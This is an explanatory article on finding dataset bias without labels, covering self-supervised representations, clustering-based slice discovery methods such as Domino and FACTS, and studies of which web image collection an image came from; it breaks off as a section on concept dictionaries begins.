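# Detecting bias in unlabelled data with self-supervised representations

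## What does it mean to look for bias in data that nobody has labelled?

Machine-learning systems learn patterns from their training data, and some of those patterns are accidents of how people collected the data. Analysts usually find these accidents by counting labels that people have added to record what each photograph, text or patient file contains. Bias detection in unlabelled data means trying to find them without such labels. It relies on models that have learned, without human labels, to turn each item into a list of numbers, with similar items getting similar numbers. Clusters and repeated pairings among the numbers can then point to a lopsided dataset, or to a kind of input on which a system often fails.

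ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that has long been a standard test in computer vision. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) estimates that about 75% of the photographs in its leatherback sea turtle class were taken on beaches and 15% underwater. The labels name the animal but don't record whether the photograph was taken on a beach.

With no instruction about what to look for, a program could find that these photographs fall into a large sandy group and a small blue one, and it could measure the size of each. It could not learn from the pixels that the collection was supposed to be about turtles and not beaches, or that 75% is a strange figure. Leatherbacks live in the open ocean, and apart from hatchlings, almost only nesting females come ashore. Anyone who knows this can guess that the figure reflects where people take photographs.

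### Skew, spurious correlation and harm

The word "bias" covers several different claims about those turtles, and each needs its own evidence.

A dataset has a statistical skew when a feature appears in it more or less often than in a stated reference distribution. Calling a feature "over-represented" is meaningful only relative to such a reference. For example, the beach photographs are heavily skewed relative to where leatherbacks spend their lives, but may not be skewed at all relative to where people encounter them.

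A spurious correlation is a feature that predicts the task label in the data without being part of what the label means. The task label is the answer a classifier is meant to give, here "leatherback sea turtle". Sand predicts the turtle label if it is more common in turtle photographs than in the rest of ImageNet, and a classifier that relies on sand may miss a turtle at sea. A dataset can be skewed towards a feature without that feature being a spurious correlation. If 75% of the photographs in every ImageNet class came from beaches, the dataset would be heavily skewed, but sand would not predict any label. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the subject, writes a spurious correlation as a pair ⟨y, a⟩ of a class label y and an attribute a, and the same attribute can pair with several classes, as sand might with turtles and crabs.

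Statisticians call any correlation that is not causal "spurious". *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which vary together because both follow the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night. The correlation between sand and turtles is also spurious by this test, since putting sand under an animal does not make it a turtle.

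A harmful bias is a pattern that wrongs or disadvantages people. A correlation between turtles and sand does neither, but a hiring model that marks down applications mentioning a women's college would disadvantage those applicants. The two patterns could look the same statistically, since each is a correlation between a feature and a label. The hiring pattern is harmful because of who bears the errors and what the employer owes them, and the vectors don't contain that information.

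### Which labels are missing, and why

A dataset may lack group labels or bias labels as well as task labels. A group label records which social or other group an item belongs to, such as a person's gender or the hospital a scan came from. A bias label records whether an item has the suspect feature, such as "on sand" or "not on sand". Research on repairing biased classifiers tends to treat group and bias labels as the same thing, because a "group" in that literature is usually a combination of class and attribute, such as turtles that are not on sand.

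Methods called "unsupervised" do without different items on this list. *Say My Name* (2024) calls its method for diagnosing image classifiers unsupervised because it assumes no prior knowledge of the bias, but the method does use knowledge of the task. Just Train Twice, a well-known repair method, uses one model's output to pick out the examples that go against the bias. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) lists it among methods that avoid group labels in training. A comparison in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) notes that it still needs bias labels on the validation data, the held-out examples that researchers use for tuning. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who saw only one would get the wrong idea of the labels the method needs.

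That comparison also gives a rough idea of how much bias labels help. It covers Waterbirds, a test set in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land, and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. The figures are worst-group accuracy, the percentage of correct answers in the group where the classifier does worst. Every row starts from a classifier trained on task labels.

| Method | Bias labels needed | Parts retrained | Waterbirds | CelebA |
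|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | none | 45.9 | 43.4 |
| Gradient probes | none | none | 63.8 | 53.8 |
| Just Train Twice | validation data | whole model | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| DFR | validation data | last layer | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| Group DRO | training and validation data | whole model | 91.4 | 88.9 |

The paper introduces the gradient-probe method. Group DRO trains the model to minimise its error on the worst group, and DFR retrains only the last layer on a small set balanced across groups. On Waterbirds, the two label-free results came from a smaller network than the others, which could account for part of the gap. On CelebA, all five results came from the same architecture, and the gap is wider. These methods repair bias rather than detect it, but the results show why people would want bias labels if they could get them.

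Researchers most often say they lack attribute labels because producing them takes too much time and labour. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) calls attribute annotation extremely time-consuming and labour-intensive. ImageNet's standard training set has about 1.28 million photographs. At five seconds per photograph, labelling one yes-or-no attribute would take roughly 1,800 hours, and there is no limit to the number of attributes one might check. For a training set of 1.7 billion images, labelling one attribute at the same speed would take more than two million hours.

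Labels can also be missing for privacy reasons, since people may not want to disclose their race or health, and the law can restrict who may ask. Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2024), in *Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization*, note that labels for attributes such as age, race or political views are often unavailable for text. Some methods rely on gender-specific words instead of labels, so they work for gender and little else.

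Often nobody knows what to label. For example, no one adds a column for sand to a turtle dataset until someone suspects that sand is a source of bias. Money solves the cost problem and consent may solve the privacy problem, but neither helps when the source of bias is unknown. A search without labels is most useful in this case.

### Turning a photograph into numbers

Such a search starts from a representation, also called an embedding: the vector, or list of numbers, that a trained model assigns to an input. Real representations run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, which usually have no individual meaning. Two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model assigns these vectors to three photographs:

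- a turtle on a beach: (3, 4)
- a deckchair on a beach: (4, 3)
- a turtle underwater: (4, −3)

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. All three vectors above have length 5. The beach turtle and the deckchair score (3×4 + 4×3)/25 = 0.96. The two turtles score (3×4 − 4×3)/25 = 0. In this invented model, the background determines which photographs are neighbours, so a program that grouped the photographs by similarity would put the beach turtle with the deckchair.

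The model may still have kept information about the turtle. Researchers can test for this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on frozen representations to check whether they contain some piece of information. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation and compares the sum with a threshold. The second number alone works as a probe for sand, because it is positive for both beach photographs and negative for the underwater one. A probe for turtles can multiply the first number by 7 and add the second, which gives 25 for both turtles and 31 for the deckchair, so a threshold of 28 separates them. A representation can therefore contain information that does not affect which items are close together.

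Some line will nearly always fit three photographs, so researchers score probes on examples they weren't trained on. Somebody also has to label a set of photographs "sand" or "no sand" before a probe can learn the weights. Researchers can therefore use a probe to test for a bias they already suspect, but they need another way to discover what to test for.

### How a model trains without labels

Self-supervised learning trains a model on a pretext task, which is made from the data itself. Nobody needs the task's answers, but the task is useful because, to solve it, a network has to build representations that capture much of what the data contain.

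Contrastive learning makes a matching game out of photographs. In SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, a program takes a batch of N photographs and makes two altered copies of each, by cropping at random, distorting the colours and blurring. A network called the encoder turns each of the 2N copies into a representation, and a small extra network turns the representation into a second vector z. For a copy i whose partner is j, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

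$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\text{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Take a batch of two photographs and τ = 0.5. If a copy has similarity 0.96 with its partner, and 0 and 0.28 with the two copies of the other photograph, the loss is about 0.34. Swap the 0.96 and the 0, so that a stranger looks like the partner, and the loss rises to about 2.26. Training adjusts the network to bring the number down over a very large number of such comparisons; with a batch of 8,192 photographs, each copy has 16,382 strangers to stand apart from. At the end the researchers discard the small extra network and keep the encoder.

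The choice of alterations determines which differences the model should ignore. Crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, and Chen and colleagues showed that colour histograms alone can tell images apart. They conjectured that a network given only crops would match colours and learn little else, so SimCLR also distorts the colours. With these alterations, a linear probe on SimCLR's best representations predicted the correct ImageNet class 76.5% of the time, matching a standard network trained on the labels.

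Self-distillation drops the strangers. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, described a version called DINO, which uses two networks of identical design, a student and a teacher. The program cuts two large crops and several small ones from a photograph. The student processes all of them, the teacher only the large ones, and training pushes the student's output for each crop towards the teacher's output for a different crop of the same photograph. From a patch of flipper, in effect, the student has to produce what the teacher produced from most of the turtle. Nobody trains the teacher directly. After each step its weights move slightly towards the student's, so that it is a running average of past students:

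$$\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$$

with λ starting at 0.996 and rising to 1.

The two networks could match perfectly without learning anything by giving the same output for every photograph. DINO prevents this collapse with two adjustments to the teacher's output. Centring subtracts a running average, which stops any one dimension from dominating but pushes the output towards being uniform across all dimensions. Sharpening exaggerates the differences between dimensions, which has the opposite effect, so the two adjustments balance each other.

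Caron and colleagues then checked whether neighbours in the representation are alike. They classified each test photograph by a vote among the nearest labelled photographs, and the predicted class was correct 78.3% of the time on ImageNet, although the model was trained without labels. Much later work in this field relies on such results. The DINO line has since grown to the 6.7-billion-parameter DINOv3 (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, *DINOv3*, 2025). *UltraBench 2* (September 2026) still used smaller models derived from it as a strong general-purpose baseline for ultrasound images.

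The remaining family of methods hides part of the input and trains a network to fill it in. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the language model BERT to predict 15% of the word pieces in each passage. They replaced most of these with a blank marker, but replaced one in ten with a random word piece and left another one in ten unchanged, because the text the finished model handles never contains blanks.

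Images need a larger share of their content hidden than text does. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cuts each image into patches and hides 75% of them. An encoder processes the visible patches, a smaller decoder predicts the missing pixels, and the loss is the squared error on the hidden patches. The proportion is high because images are repetitive. A network can fill in one missing square of beach by extending the sand around it, without understanding what the picture shows, whereas predicting a missing word usually takes some understanding of the sentence. Depending on the proportion hidden, the accuracy of a linear probe ranged from 54.6% to 73.5%.

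### Captions as a borderline case

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduces CLIP, which is trained contrastively on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them online. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. For each batch of N image-text pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched pairings.

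Nobody labelled these images for the purpose, but people did write their captions, and a caption such as "leatherback nesting at dawn" contains the task label and a hint of the background. Researchers have never agreed on what to call learning from captions. Radford and colleagues found four earlier projects in which researchers trained models on images paired with text and called the approach unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised, respectively. Siméoni and colleagues count CLIP as weakly supervised.

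The difference matters for bias detection because captions describe only some of what an image shows. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) compared CLIP with matched image-only models and found that what the captions describe influences CLIP's representations. CLIP might therefore represent a background that captions seldom mention more weakly than one they always mention, though this is an inference that the study did not test. Captions are also no longer necessary for training a strong model. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) trained both types on the same images, and the image-only models matched CLIP on a wide range of tests. It seems best to call CLIP "caption-trained" and reserve "self-supervised" for models that learned from the data alone.

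### The choices already in the data

A model trained without captions still learns from photographs that people chose to take, post and keep. Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that unlabelled data therefore still contains human supervision. For example, a photographer centres a turtle in the frame, and a dataset builder keeps the sharp picture and drops the one with half a flipper in it. Lao ran ordinary image searches for "tiger" and "cup" and found tigers in standard poses in the middle of the frame, and cups with their handles mostly to the right. These regularities come from people's choices rather than an algorithm, and a model trained on such images inherits them.

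Human choices also enter through the training task. Contrastive learning assumes that two crops of a photograph show the same thing, which is true of a photograph centred on a turtle but not of a street scene or a microscope slide. Treating mirror images as equivalent is harmless for animals, but mirroring a road sign can reverse its meaning. Lao adds that DINO-type models become more accurate on ImageNet with more training data when the images centre on single objects, but less accurate when the added images are more generic. That evidence is weaker than it looks because ImageNet's own photographs centre on single objects, so the test may favour models trained on similar images.

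DINOv3 is a better example because Siméoni and colleagues measured the effects of their data choices. They began with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, which had already passed the platform's moderation. They clustered these images using an earlier model's representations to build a balanced subset of 1,689 million, and also retrieved images that resembled chosen existing datasets. One training batch in ten came purely from ImageNet, without its labels. In shorter trial runs, training on the curated mixture instead of the raw pool raised the score from 70.1% to 87.0% on iNaturalist, a test of recognising species, but only from 84.8% to 87.2% on ImageNet.

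Collections also differ in ways their makers did not intend. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained networks to identify which of three large web collections an image came from. The networks were right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The only label was the name of the collection, so nobody had to annotate the images.

As further evidence, Lao and his assistants checked whether the methods in all 287 papers with "unsupervised" in the title at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, from 2020 to 2025 relied on models that somebody else had already trained. That reliance grew steadily over the period. A large share of the borrowed models came from a few families: DINO, CLIP, two other self-supervised methods called MoCo and SwAV, and diffusion models, which generate images. CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of captions, so some of the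 work called "unsupervised" depends on them. With borrowing this concentrated, two bias-detection methods may agree about a dataset because they use the same borrowed representation, and then the second result adds little to the first.

Lao considers the objection that all learning involves human choices, starting with the design of the camera, so the distinction is only a matter of words. He agrees that it does, but replies that because assumptions are unavoidable, authors should state them. This reply works, though "supervision" is a stretch for some of his examples, since a cup handle that points right doesn't correct a model's answer. Readers can reject the word and still adopt his remedy, a short checklist on which authors declare what pretrained model they used, what data it was trained on, how people filtered those data and which differences the training ignored. For the leatherbacks,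 the entry would record that the method for measuring ImageNet's biases used CLIP's caption-trained representations and ImageNet's own class labels, but no label for sand.

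## What can clustering a representation reveal?

Once a model has turned a dataset into vectors, an analyst can group nearby vectors and examine how the groups differ. The analyst doesn't have to define the groups beforehand, so clustering can reveal a pattern that no one thought to label.

The usual pipeline has four steps. A pretrained model represents each item, such as a photograph, text or student record, as a vector. A second program compresses the vectors, often from several hundred numbers to a few dozen, because distances between points become more alike, and so less informative, as the number of dimensions grows. A clustering algorithm then divides the compressed vectors into groups. Finally, the analyst compares the groups using recorded information about their members, such as how often a classifier gets them wrong or which website they came from.

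The first three steps need no labels beyond any used to train the pretrained model. The last step needs a record of whatever it compares. For example, a search for a classifier's errors needs task labels to identify them, even when it uses no group labels.

The best-known clustering algorithm, k-means, looks for k centres that lie as close as possible to the points around them. Let $z_i$ be the compressed vector of item i, $c_i$ the cluster that the algorithm puts it in, and $\mu_{c_i}$ the centre of that cluster. k-means tries to minimise the total squared distance:

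$$\min_{c,\,\mu}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert z_i-\mu_{c_i}\rVert^2$$

K-means starts from k provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The result depends on the starting centres, so people run the algorithm many times and keep the result with the lowest total squared distance from points to their centres.

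The three invented photographs from the previous section had the vectors (3, 4) for the turtle on a beach, (4, 3) for the deckchair on a beach and (4, −3) for the turtle underwater. With k = 2, grouping the two beach photographs gives a total squared distance to the cluster means of 1. Grouping the two turtles gives 25, and the remaining split gives 18. k-means minimises this total, so it separates beach from water. It splits the data along the largest differences in the representation, whatever those differences are about.

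### Choices that change the clusters

The analyst has to choose the number of clusters, and a poor choice can hide a real problem or suggest one that doesn't exist. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 20 of 50 images of turtles at sea, and these 50 images end up in a cluster with 350 others that contain 28 errors. The cluster's error rate is 12%, which largely hides the 40% error rate on turtles at sea. More clusters might isolate the turtles, but error rates in small clusters are noisy. If a classifier is wrong 8.7% of the time everywhere, about one in eleven clusters of 20 images will show an error rate of 20% or more by chance.

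The compression method matters too. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most and discards the others, so a rare or subtle feature may disappear. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours and lays the points out in fewer dimensions so that linked points stay close. It can follow curved shapes that PCA flattens, but it can make loose groups look tighter than they were.

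In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) compared these options on images from three web collections. They split the images into three clusters and matched each cluster to a different collection, choosing the matching that placed the most images correctly. Guessing would place 33.33% correctly. Clustering the uncompressed vectors placed 40.02%, PCA 39.96% and UMAP 46.95%, so UMAP doubled the margin over guessing without any change to the images. UMAP also raised the score on CIFAR-10, a test set with ten known classes, from 75.10% to 81.80%, which they take as evidence that it preserves real structure. They may be right, but the score still depends on the pipeline as well as the data.

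### Looking for slices

A slice is a subset of the data that shares some feature and on which a model does worse than average. Some classifiers that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, for example, rely on the presence of a chest drain, which doctors use to treat the condition. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Domino* that such classifiers often make mistakes on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be life-threatening. If the records don't mention drains, nobody can look up the error rates for patients with and without one.

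Ordinary clustering may not isolate these patients, because a drain could be a minor feature of the representation. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that adding the classifier's loss on each image to the image's vector before clustering often fails to solve this problem, probably because the loss is only one number among many.

Their method, Domino, instead fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several overlapping groups. For each group it estimates where the vectors lie and what mix of labels and predictions the members have. If image i has vector $z_i$, task label $y_i$ and prediction $\hat y_i$, Domino maximises

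$$\sum_{i}\log\sum_{j}P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where $S_j$ stands for membership of cluster j. The first factor is the cluster's share of the data. The second is high when the image's vector lies near the middle of the cluster, and the last two are high when its label and its prediction are common there. The algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each image is to belong to each cluster and re-estimating the clusters from those probabilities.

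The exponent γ sets how much the label and prediction count relative to the vector. Suppose an image's prediction has probability 0.9 in one cluster and 0.5 in another. With γ = 1, the prediction favours the first cluster by a factor of 1.8. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10, which raises the factor to about 357. They advise lowering γ when the images in a cluster have no visible theme, and raising it when the clusters contain too few errors.

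Domino's formula includes the label and the prediction separately, so it tends to put false alarms and missed cases in different clusters. A method that used only the loss could not tell them apart. Domino fits 25 clusters and returns those where the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of labels. This score can miss a cluster in which opposite errors cancel out. For example, if a classifier misses 25 of the 50 birds in a cluster and reports a bird in 25 of its 50 empty skies, it is wrong half the time, but birds make up half of both the labels and the predictions. Domino makes such clusters less likely by starting each cluster from a single combination of label and prediction, such as birds that the classifier missed.

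To name a cluster of photographs, Domino averages the CLIP vectors of its members and subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class. It then searches thousands of phrases for the one whose CLIP vector best matches the difference. The method needs no group or bias labels, but it needs task labels, the classifier's predictions and a representation trained on images with captions. For the X-rays, the Domino team trained models on images paired with radiologists' reports.

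### Exaggerating a correlation to find its exceptions

A classifier's errors reveal little about a spurious correlation if the classifier has memorised the exceptions to it. In *FACTS*, Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) built a dataset in which each class mostly appeared in one setting, such as birds on grass. An ordinary network's accuracy on the training images differed by only 0.1 percentage points between the typical cases and the exceptions.

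FACTS therefore first trains a deliberately crude classifier. It adds a heavy penalty on large weights to the usual training loss, so the network can fit only simple patterns. If most aeroplanes in the data are in the sky, the classifier learns to predict "aeroplane" from the sky and confidently misclassifies an aeroplane on water. In the experiment with birds on grass, this widened the gap from 0.1 to 23 points.

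The size of the penalty matters, and the researchers chose it without bias labels. They trained the network with several penalties and kept the one for which the probability given to the correct class varied most within each class. A wide spread suggests that the network is confidently right about one part of the class and confidently wrong about another.

The second stage resembles Domino, with two main differences. FACTS fits a separate mixture model with 36 clusters for each class, while Domino fits one model across all classes. FACTS also uses all of the crude classifier's output scores instead of only the predicted class, so low-confidence and high-confidence predictions can fall into different clusters. It then ranks the clusters by accuracy and shows an analyst the worst. Like Domino, it requires task labels and CLIP but no record of the suspect feature. *ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini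 and colleagues, 2024) describes a later variant that can be added to either method. It keeps only the parts of each image that most influenced the classifier, then computes the CLIP vectors.

In FACTS, Yenamandra and colleagues assume that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the class, that it occurs mostly with one class and that no image contains more than one such feature. The last assumption would fail for a leatherback photographed on sand beside a measuring tape, if both sand and tape predicted the label. An easily learned feature is also not necessarily spurious. A crude classifier of zebras might rely on stripes, and FACTS could then return a cluster of zebras half hidden by grass, which are difficult to classify but are not evidence of bias.

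### Why a cluster of errors needs fresh data

Suppose a classifier makes 348 errors on 4,000 images, and a clustering method returns a cluster of 400 images with 60 errors. The error rate is 15% inside the cluster and 8% outside it, where there are 288 errors in 3,600 images. A standard test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance:

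$$z=\frac{0.15-0.08}{\sqrt{0.087\,(1-0.087)\left(\frac{1}{400}+\frac{1}{3600}\right)}}\approx 4.7$$

Here 0.087 is the overall error rate. Among 400 images chosen without regard to the errors, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 400,000 tries.

However, Domino and FACTS both use the classifier's output to form the clusters, and someone then picks out the worst ones. This can produce a high z even when there is no slice to find. Suppose the 348 errors were scattered at random and the images were divided into 40 neighbourhoods of 100. The average neighbourhood would have 8.7 errors, but some would have more. A method that could join the four worst into one cluster would typically collect about 54 errors in 400 images, for a z of about 3.6. With 400 neighbourhoods of 10 images, joining the worst 40 would typically give about 103 errors and a z of nearly 13.

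Real methods have less freedom than this, because the images in a cluster must also have similar vectors. It is hard to say how much less, so there is no simple correction for the 4.7.

The analyst can solve this problem by keeping the fitted clusters, sorting new images into them by the same rule and counting the errors again. If the errors were random, 400 new images in the cluster would contain about 35 errors on average, however many the first 400 had. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino this way, fitting the clusters on one set of images and applying them to another. Neither set should include images used to train the classifier, which may have memorised their labels.

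The description of a cluster needs a test of its own. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, who ran a user study of slice discovery, give the example of a practitioner who concludes that a car's object detector fails on stop signs in snow. That conclusion covers every snowy stop sign, including any that the detector found and that never entered the cluster. Johnson and colleagues therefore collected a new sample of images to match each description and estimated the performance gap:

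$$\text{gap}=\text{accuracy on the whole class}-\text{accuracy on images that match the description}$$

They count a description as correct if the gap exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 20 percentage points. If the 4,000 images all belonged to one class and the description fitted the cluster exactly, the gap would be 91.3% − 85% = 6.3 points. The cluster would fail that threshold despite its z of 4.7, because a high z means only that the difference is unlikely to be luck, and with enough images even a tiny difference is statistically significant. The check also needs enough images to detect the gap. Johnson and colleagues labelled at most 40 per description, and with 40 images the standard error on an accuracy of 85% is about 5.6 points, which is too large to detect a gap of 6.3 reliably.

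### Name That Dataset

Analysts can also compare clusters by where their members came from. This use grew out of Name That Dataset, a game in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) in which players guess which dataset an image came from. Torralba and Efros reasoned that this should be hard if datasets were fair samples of the visual world. The game's twelve datasets range from COIL-100, which shows small objects on a black background, to ImageNet. A simple classifier that used low-level image statistics did much better than chance.

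Researchers spent the next decade building larger and more varied collections. Liu and He, whose networks named the source correctly 84.7% of the time, used three of them:

- YFCC consists of photographs from Flickr.
- CC consists of captioned images from across the web.
- DataComp consists of filtered images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning tried the same task and averaged 45.4%, although they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

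As a control, Liu and He drew three sets at random from YFCC alone. With up to 1,000 images per set, networks could memorise which set every training image belonged to, but they scored about 33% on new images, which is what guessing would give. The high score on the real collections therefore reflects something that the images in each collection share.

The score does not identify that shared property or show which collection is skewed. If three collections all differ from one another, at most one can match a given reference distribution.

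To rule out trivial cues such as image compression, Liu and He distorted the colours, added noise, blurred the images and reduced their resolution. Accuracy remained far above chance, even at resolutions of 64 by 64 pixels (78.4%) and 32 by 32 (68.4%). They concluded that the networks were using more than low-level traces.

### Traces left by resizing

Saleknia and Sabokrou noticed that the collections differ in the original size of their images. Small images are common in DataComp, for example. Networks usually take images of one fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels, so a program first has to shrink the large images and enlarge the small ones. Both operations leave faint traces that depend on the original size. A network could learn to identify an image's collection from these traces, without using anything the image depicts.

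The researchers trained three networks of different designs to classify images by source, reaching 84% to 87% accuracy, and then ran three experiments. In the first, they gave the trained networks 1,000 computer-generated textures that depicted nothing. At 100 by 100 pixels, a size at which DataComp dominates, the networks classified 75% to 83% of the textures as DataComp. At 640 by 640, a size more typical of CC, they classified 49% to 57% as CC.

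In the second experiment, the researchers shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224 by 224 to blur traces of the original size. Accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%. In the third, they shrank each image to 224 by 224, enlarged it back to its original size and subtracted the original from the result. Networks trained only on these residual images identified the source correctly 88% to 89% of the time, slightly more often than networks trained on the originals.

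The textures are the strongest evidence, because they had no content for the networks to use. They show that size alone can determine the answer, but not how much size matters when real content is present. The other two experiments mix traces with content. The second experiment also removed real detail, because an image at 112 by 112 pixels has a quarter as many pixels as one at 224 by 224. A residual image contains the fine detail that the shrinking destroyed, including the edges of objects, so it also has content.

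In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) had converted images from the same three collections into forms that keep some kinds of information and discard others, and trained a new classifier on each form. Chance accuracy was again 33.3%.

| What the classifier received | Correct source (%) |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0 |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2 |
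| Estimated distance of each pixel from the camera | 73.1 |
| Type of thing at each pixel, such as wall or sky | 69.8 |
| A paragraph describing the image | 66.1 |
| A sentence describing the image | 63.8 |
| Named boxes around objects | 61.9 |
| Average colour of the image | 48.5 |

Other models produced the outlines, maps and descriptions, and nobody annotated these images by hand, although some of those models had learned from human annotations.

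The descriptions are the most useful evidence because a classifier given only text cannot detect resizing traces directly. The captioning model did process the pixels, and it might describe a small, blurry image differently from a sharp one. But that seems unlikely to explain most of the gap between 33% and 66%, especially since the collections differ in ways you would expect from their origins.

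Zeng and colleagues found many outdoor scenes and groups of people in YFCC, which comes from a site for personal photographs. Indoor scenes were prominent in CC. DataComp had more products and graphics on plain backgrounds, and the fewest kinds of object per image. Its makers had selected images whose representations resembled those of ImageNet images. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this filter favoured pictures of single objects, in which case the representation used for filtering helped to create the skew.

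### What low clustering accuracy leaves open

Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that a classifier trained to identify an image's source will use any difference it can find, however trivial, and that clustering better measures differences in content. They used DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. DINOv2 is trained to produce similar outputs for differently sized crops of the same image, which should make it less sensitive to resizing. They compressed its representations with UMAP and clustered them with k-means, using the names of the collections only to score the result. They concluded from the accuracy of 46.95% that most of the apparent difference between the collections disappears.

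They also tested how sensitive each method is to traces of resizing. They enlarged DataComp images with a program that adds plausible fine detail, then tested whether each method could tell the enlarged versions from the originals. The content was the same in both, so only low-level traces could separate them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for both tasks. Clustering and the linear probe use the same frozen DINOv2 representations, while fine-tuning also retrains the last stage of the network.

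| Method | Which of three collections? | Original or enlarged? |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.33 | 50.00 |
| Clustering | 46.95 | 50.01 |
| Linear probe | 66.91 | 76.61 |
| Fine-tuning | 85.67 | 95.36 |

The probe's 66.91% shows that the frozen representations contain a good deal of information about the source that the clusters don't capture. To see how this can happen, suppose two collections, A and B, each contain photographs of people and of products. The first number in each vector is 10 for people and −10 for products, and the second is 1 for collection A and −1 for collection B. The four kinds of point are then (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1).

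With one point of each kind and k = 2, separating people from products gives a total squared distance of 4, and separating A from B gives 400. k-means minimises this total, so it separates people from products. Each cluster is then half A and half B, so the clusters identify the collection with 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. A probe that uses the second number identifies the collection correctly every time. Low clustering accuracy therefore shows that a difference is not among the largest in the representation, but not that it is absent.

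The same thing happened in the test with enlarged images, where clustering scored 50.01% on a difference that the probe detected 76.61% of the time. Saleknia and Sabokrou count this in favour of clustering, since resizing traces are meaningless. But k-means responds to the size of a difference in the representation, not its meaning, so it could also miss a modest difference in content.

The researchers checked whether three clusters were too few by varying the number from 2 to 10. They measured the match with normalised mutual information, a score that runs from 0 for unrelated groupings to 100 for identical ones. It was 9.02 with two clusters and between 6 and 8 with three or more. In the example above, the same score would be 0 with two clusters and 67 with four. But web collections contain far more than two kinds of content. If three collections shared 100 kinds and differed slightly within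 each, k-means might need about 300 clusters to show the differences, so testing up to 10 doesn't establish whether three were too few.

Larger versions of DINOv2 raised the score from 81.80% to 96.43% on CIFAR-10 but did not raise it on the web collections, so it is unlikely that the representation was too weak. Differences in content may still have obscured differences between sources, because a better model of content may make the differences in content even larger by comparison.

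Saleknia and Sabokrou's description of 46.95% as "near-chance" is also misleading. If the three clusters were equal in size and alike in composition, each would draw about 47% of its images from one collection and 26.5% from each of the other two. Each cluster's kind of image would then be nearly 1.8 times as common in one collection as in either of the others, which is a considerable skew.

Saleknia and Sabokrou looked at correctly clustered images, meaning those in the cluster matched to their own collection, to find out what the clusters reflected. They saw people and indoor scenes in CC, commercial pictures in DataComp and outdoor views in YFCC. They then wrote CLIP prompts for these themes and found that 84% to 86% of the correctly clustered images fitted the theme expected for their collection.

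The prompts in this check were tested on the same pool of images they came from, rather than on new images. The check also left out every image that fell into another collection's cluster. If the cluster matched to CC groups pictures of people together, the CC images in it will mostly show people, whatever the rest of CC contains. Zeng and colleagues, who did not exclude images in this way, found that people were more characteristic of YFCC.

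It remains unclear whether the probe's 66.91% comes from content or from leftover traces, because the test with enlarged images shows that DINOv2's frozen representations still contain traces of resizing. Liu and He's results are ambiguous in the same way. A linear probe on a masked autoencoder trained only on ImageNet identified the source 76.2% of the time, and one on an autoencoder trained on the three collections reached 78.4%.

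The probe's score is close to the 66.1% that Zeng and colleagues got from written descriptions, but the two studies used different training sets, so the similarity may be a coincidence. A more direct test would train the probe on images that had the same original size in all three collections. If the score fell towards 33%, that would suggest the probe had relied on traces of resizing. If it stayed in the sixties, content would be the more likely explanation, though other traces, such as compression artefacts, could still contribute.

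## How can a learned dictionary of concepts show what is over-represented?

A learned dictionary of concepts can describe a photograph of a turtle on a beach as part turtle and part sand, whereas clustering has to put it in one group, with either the turtles or the beaches. Using the dictionary, an analyst can count how often each concept appears and how often turtle and sand appear together.

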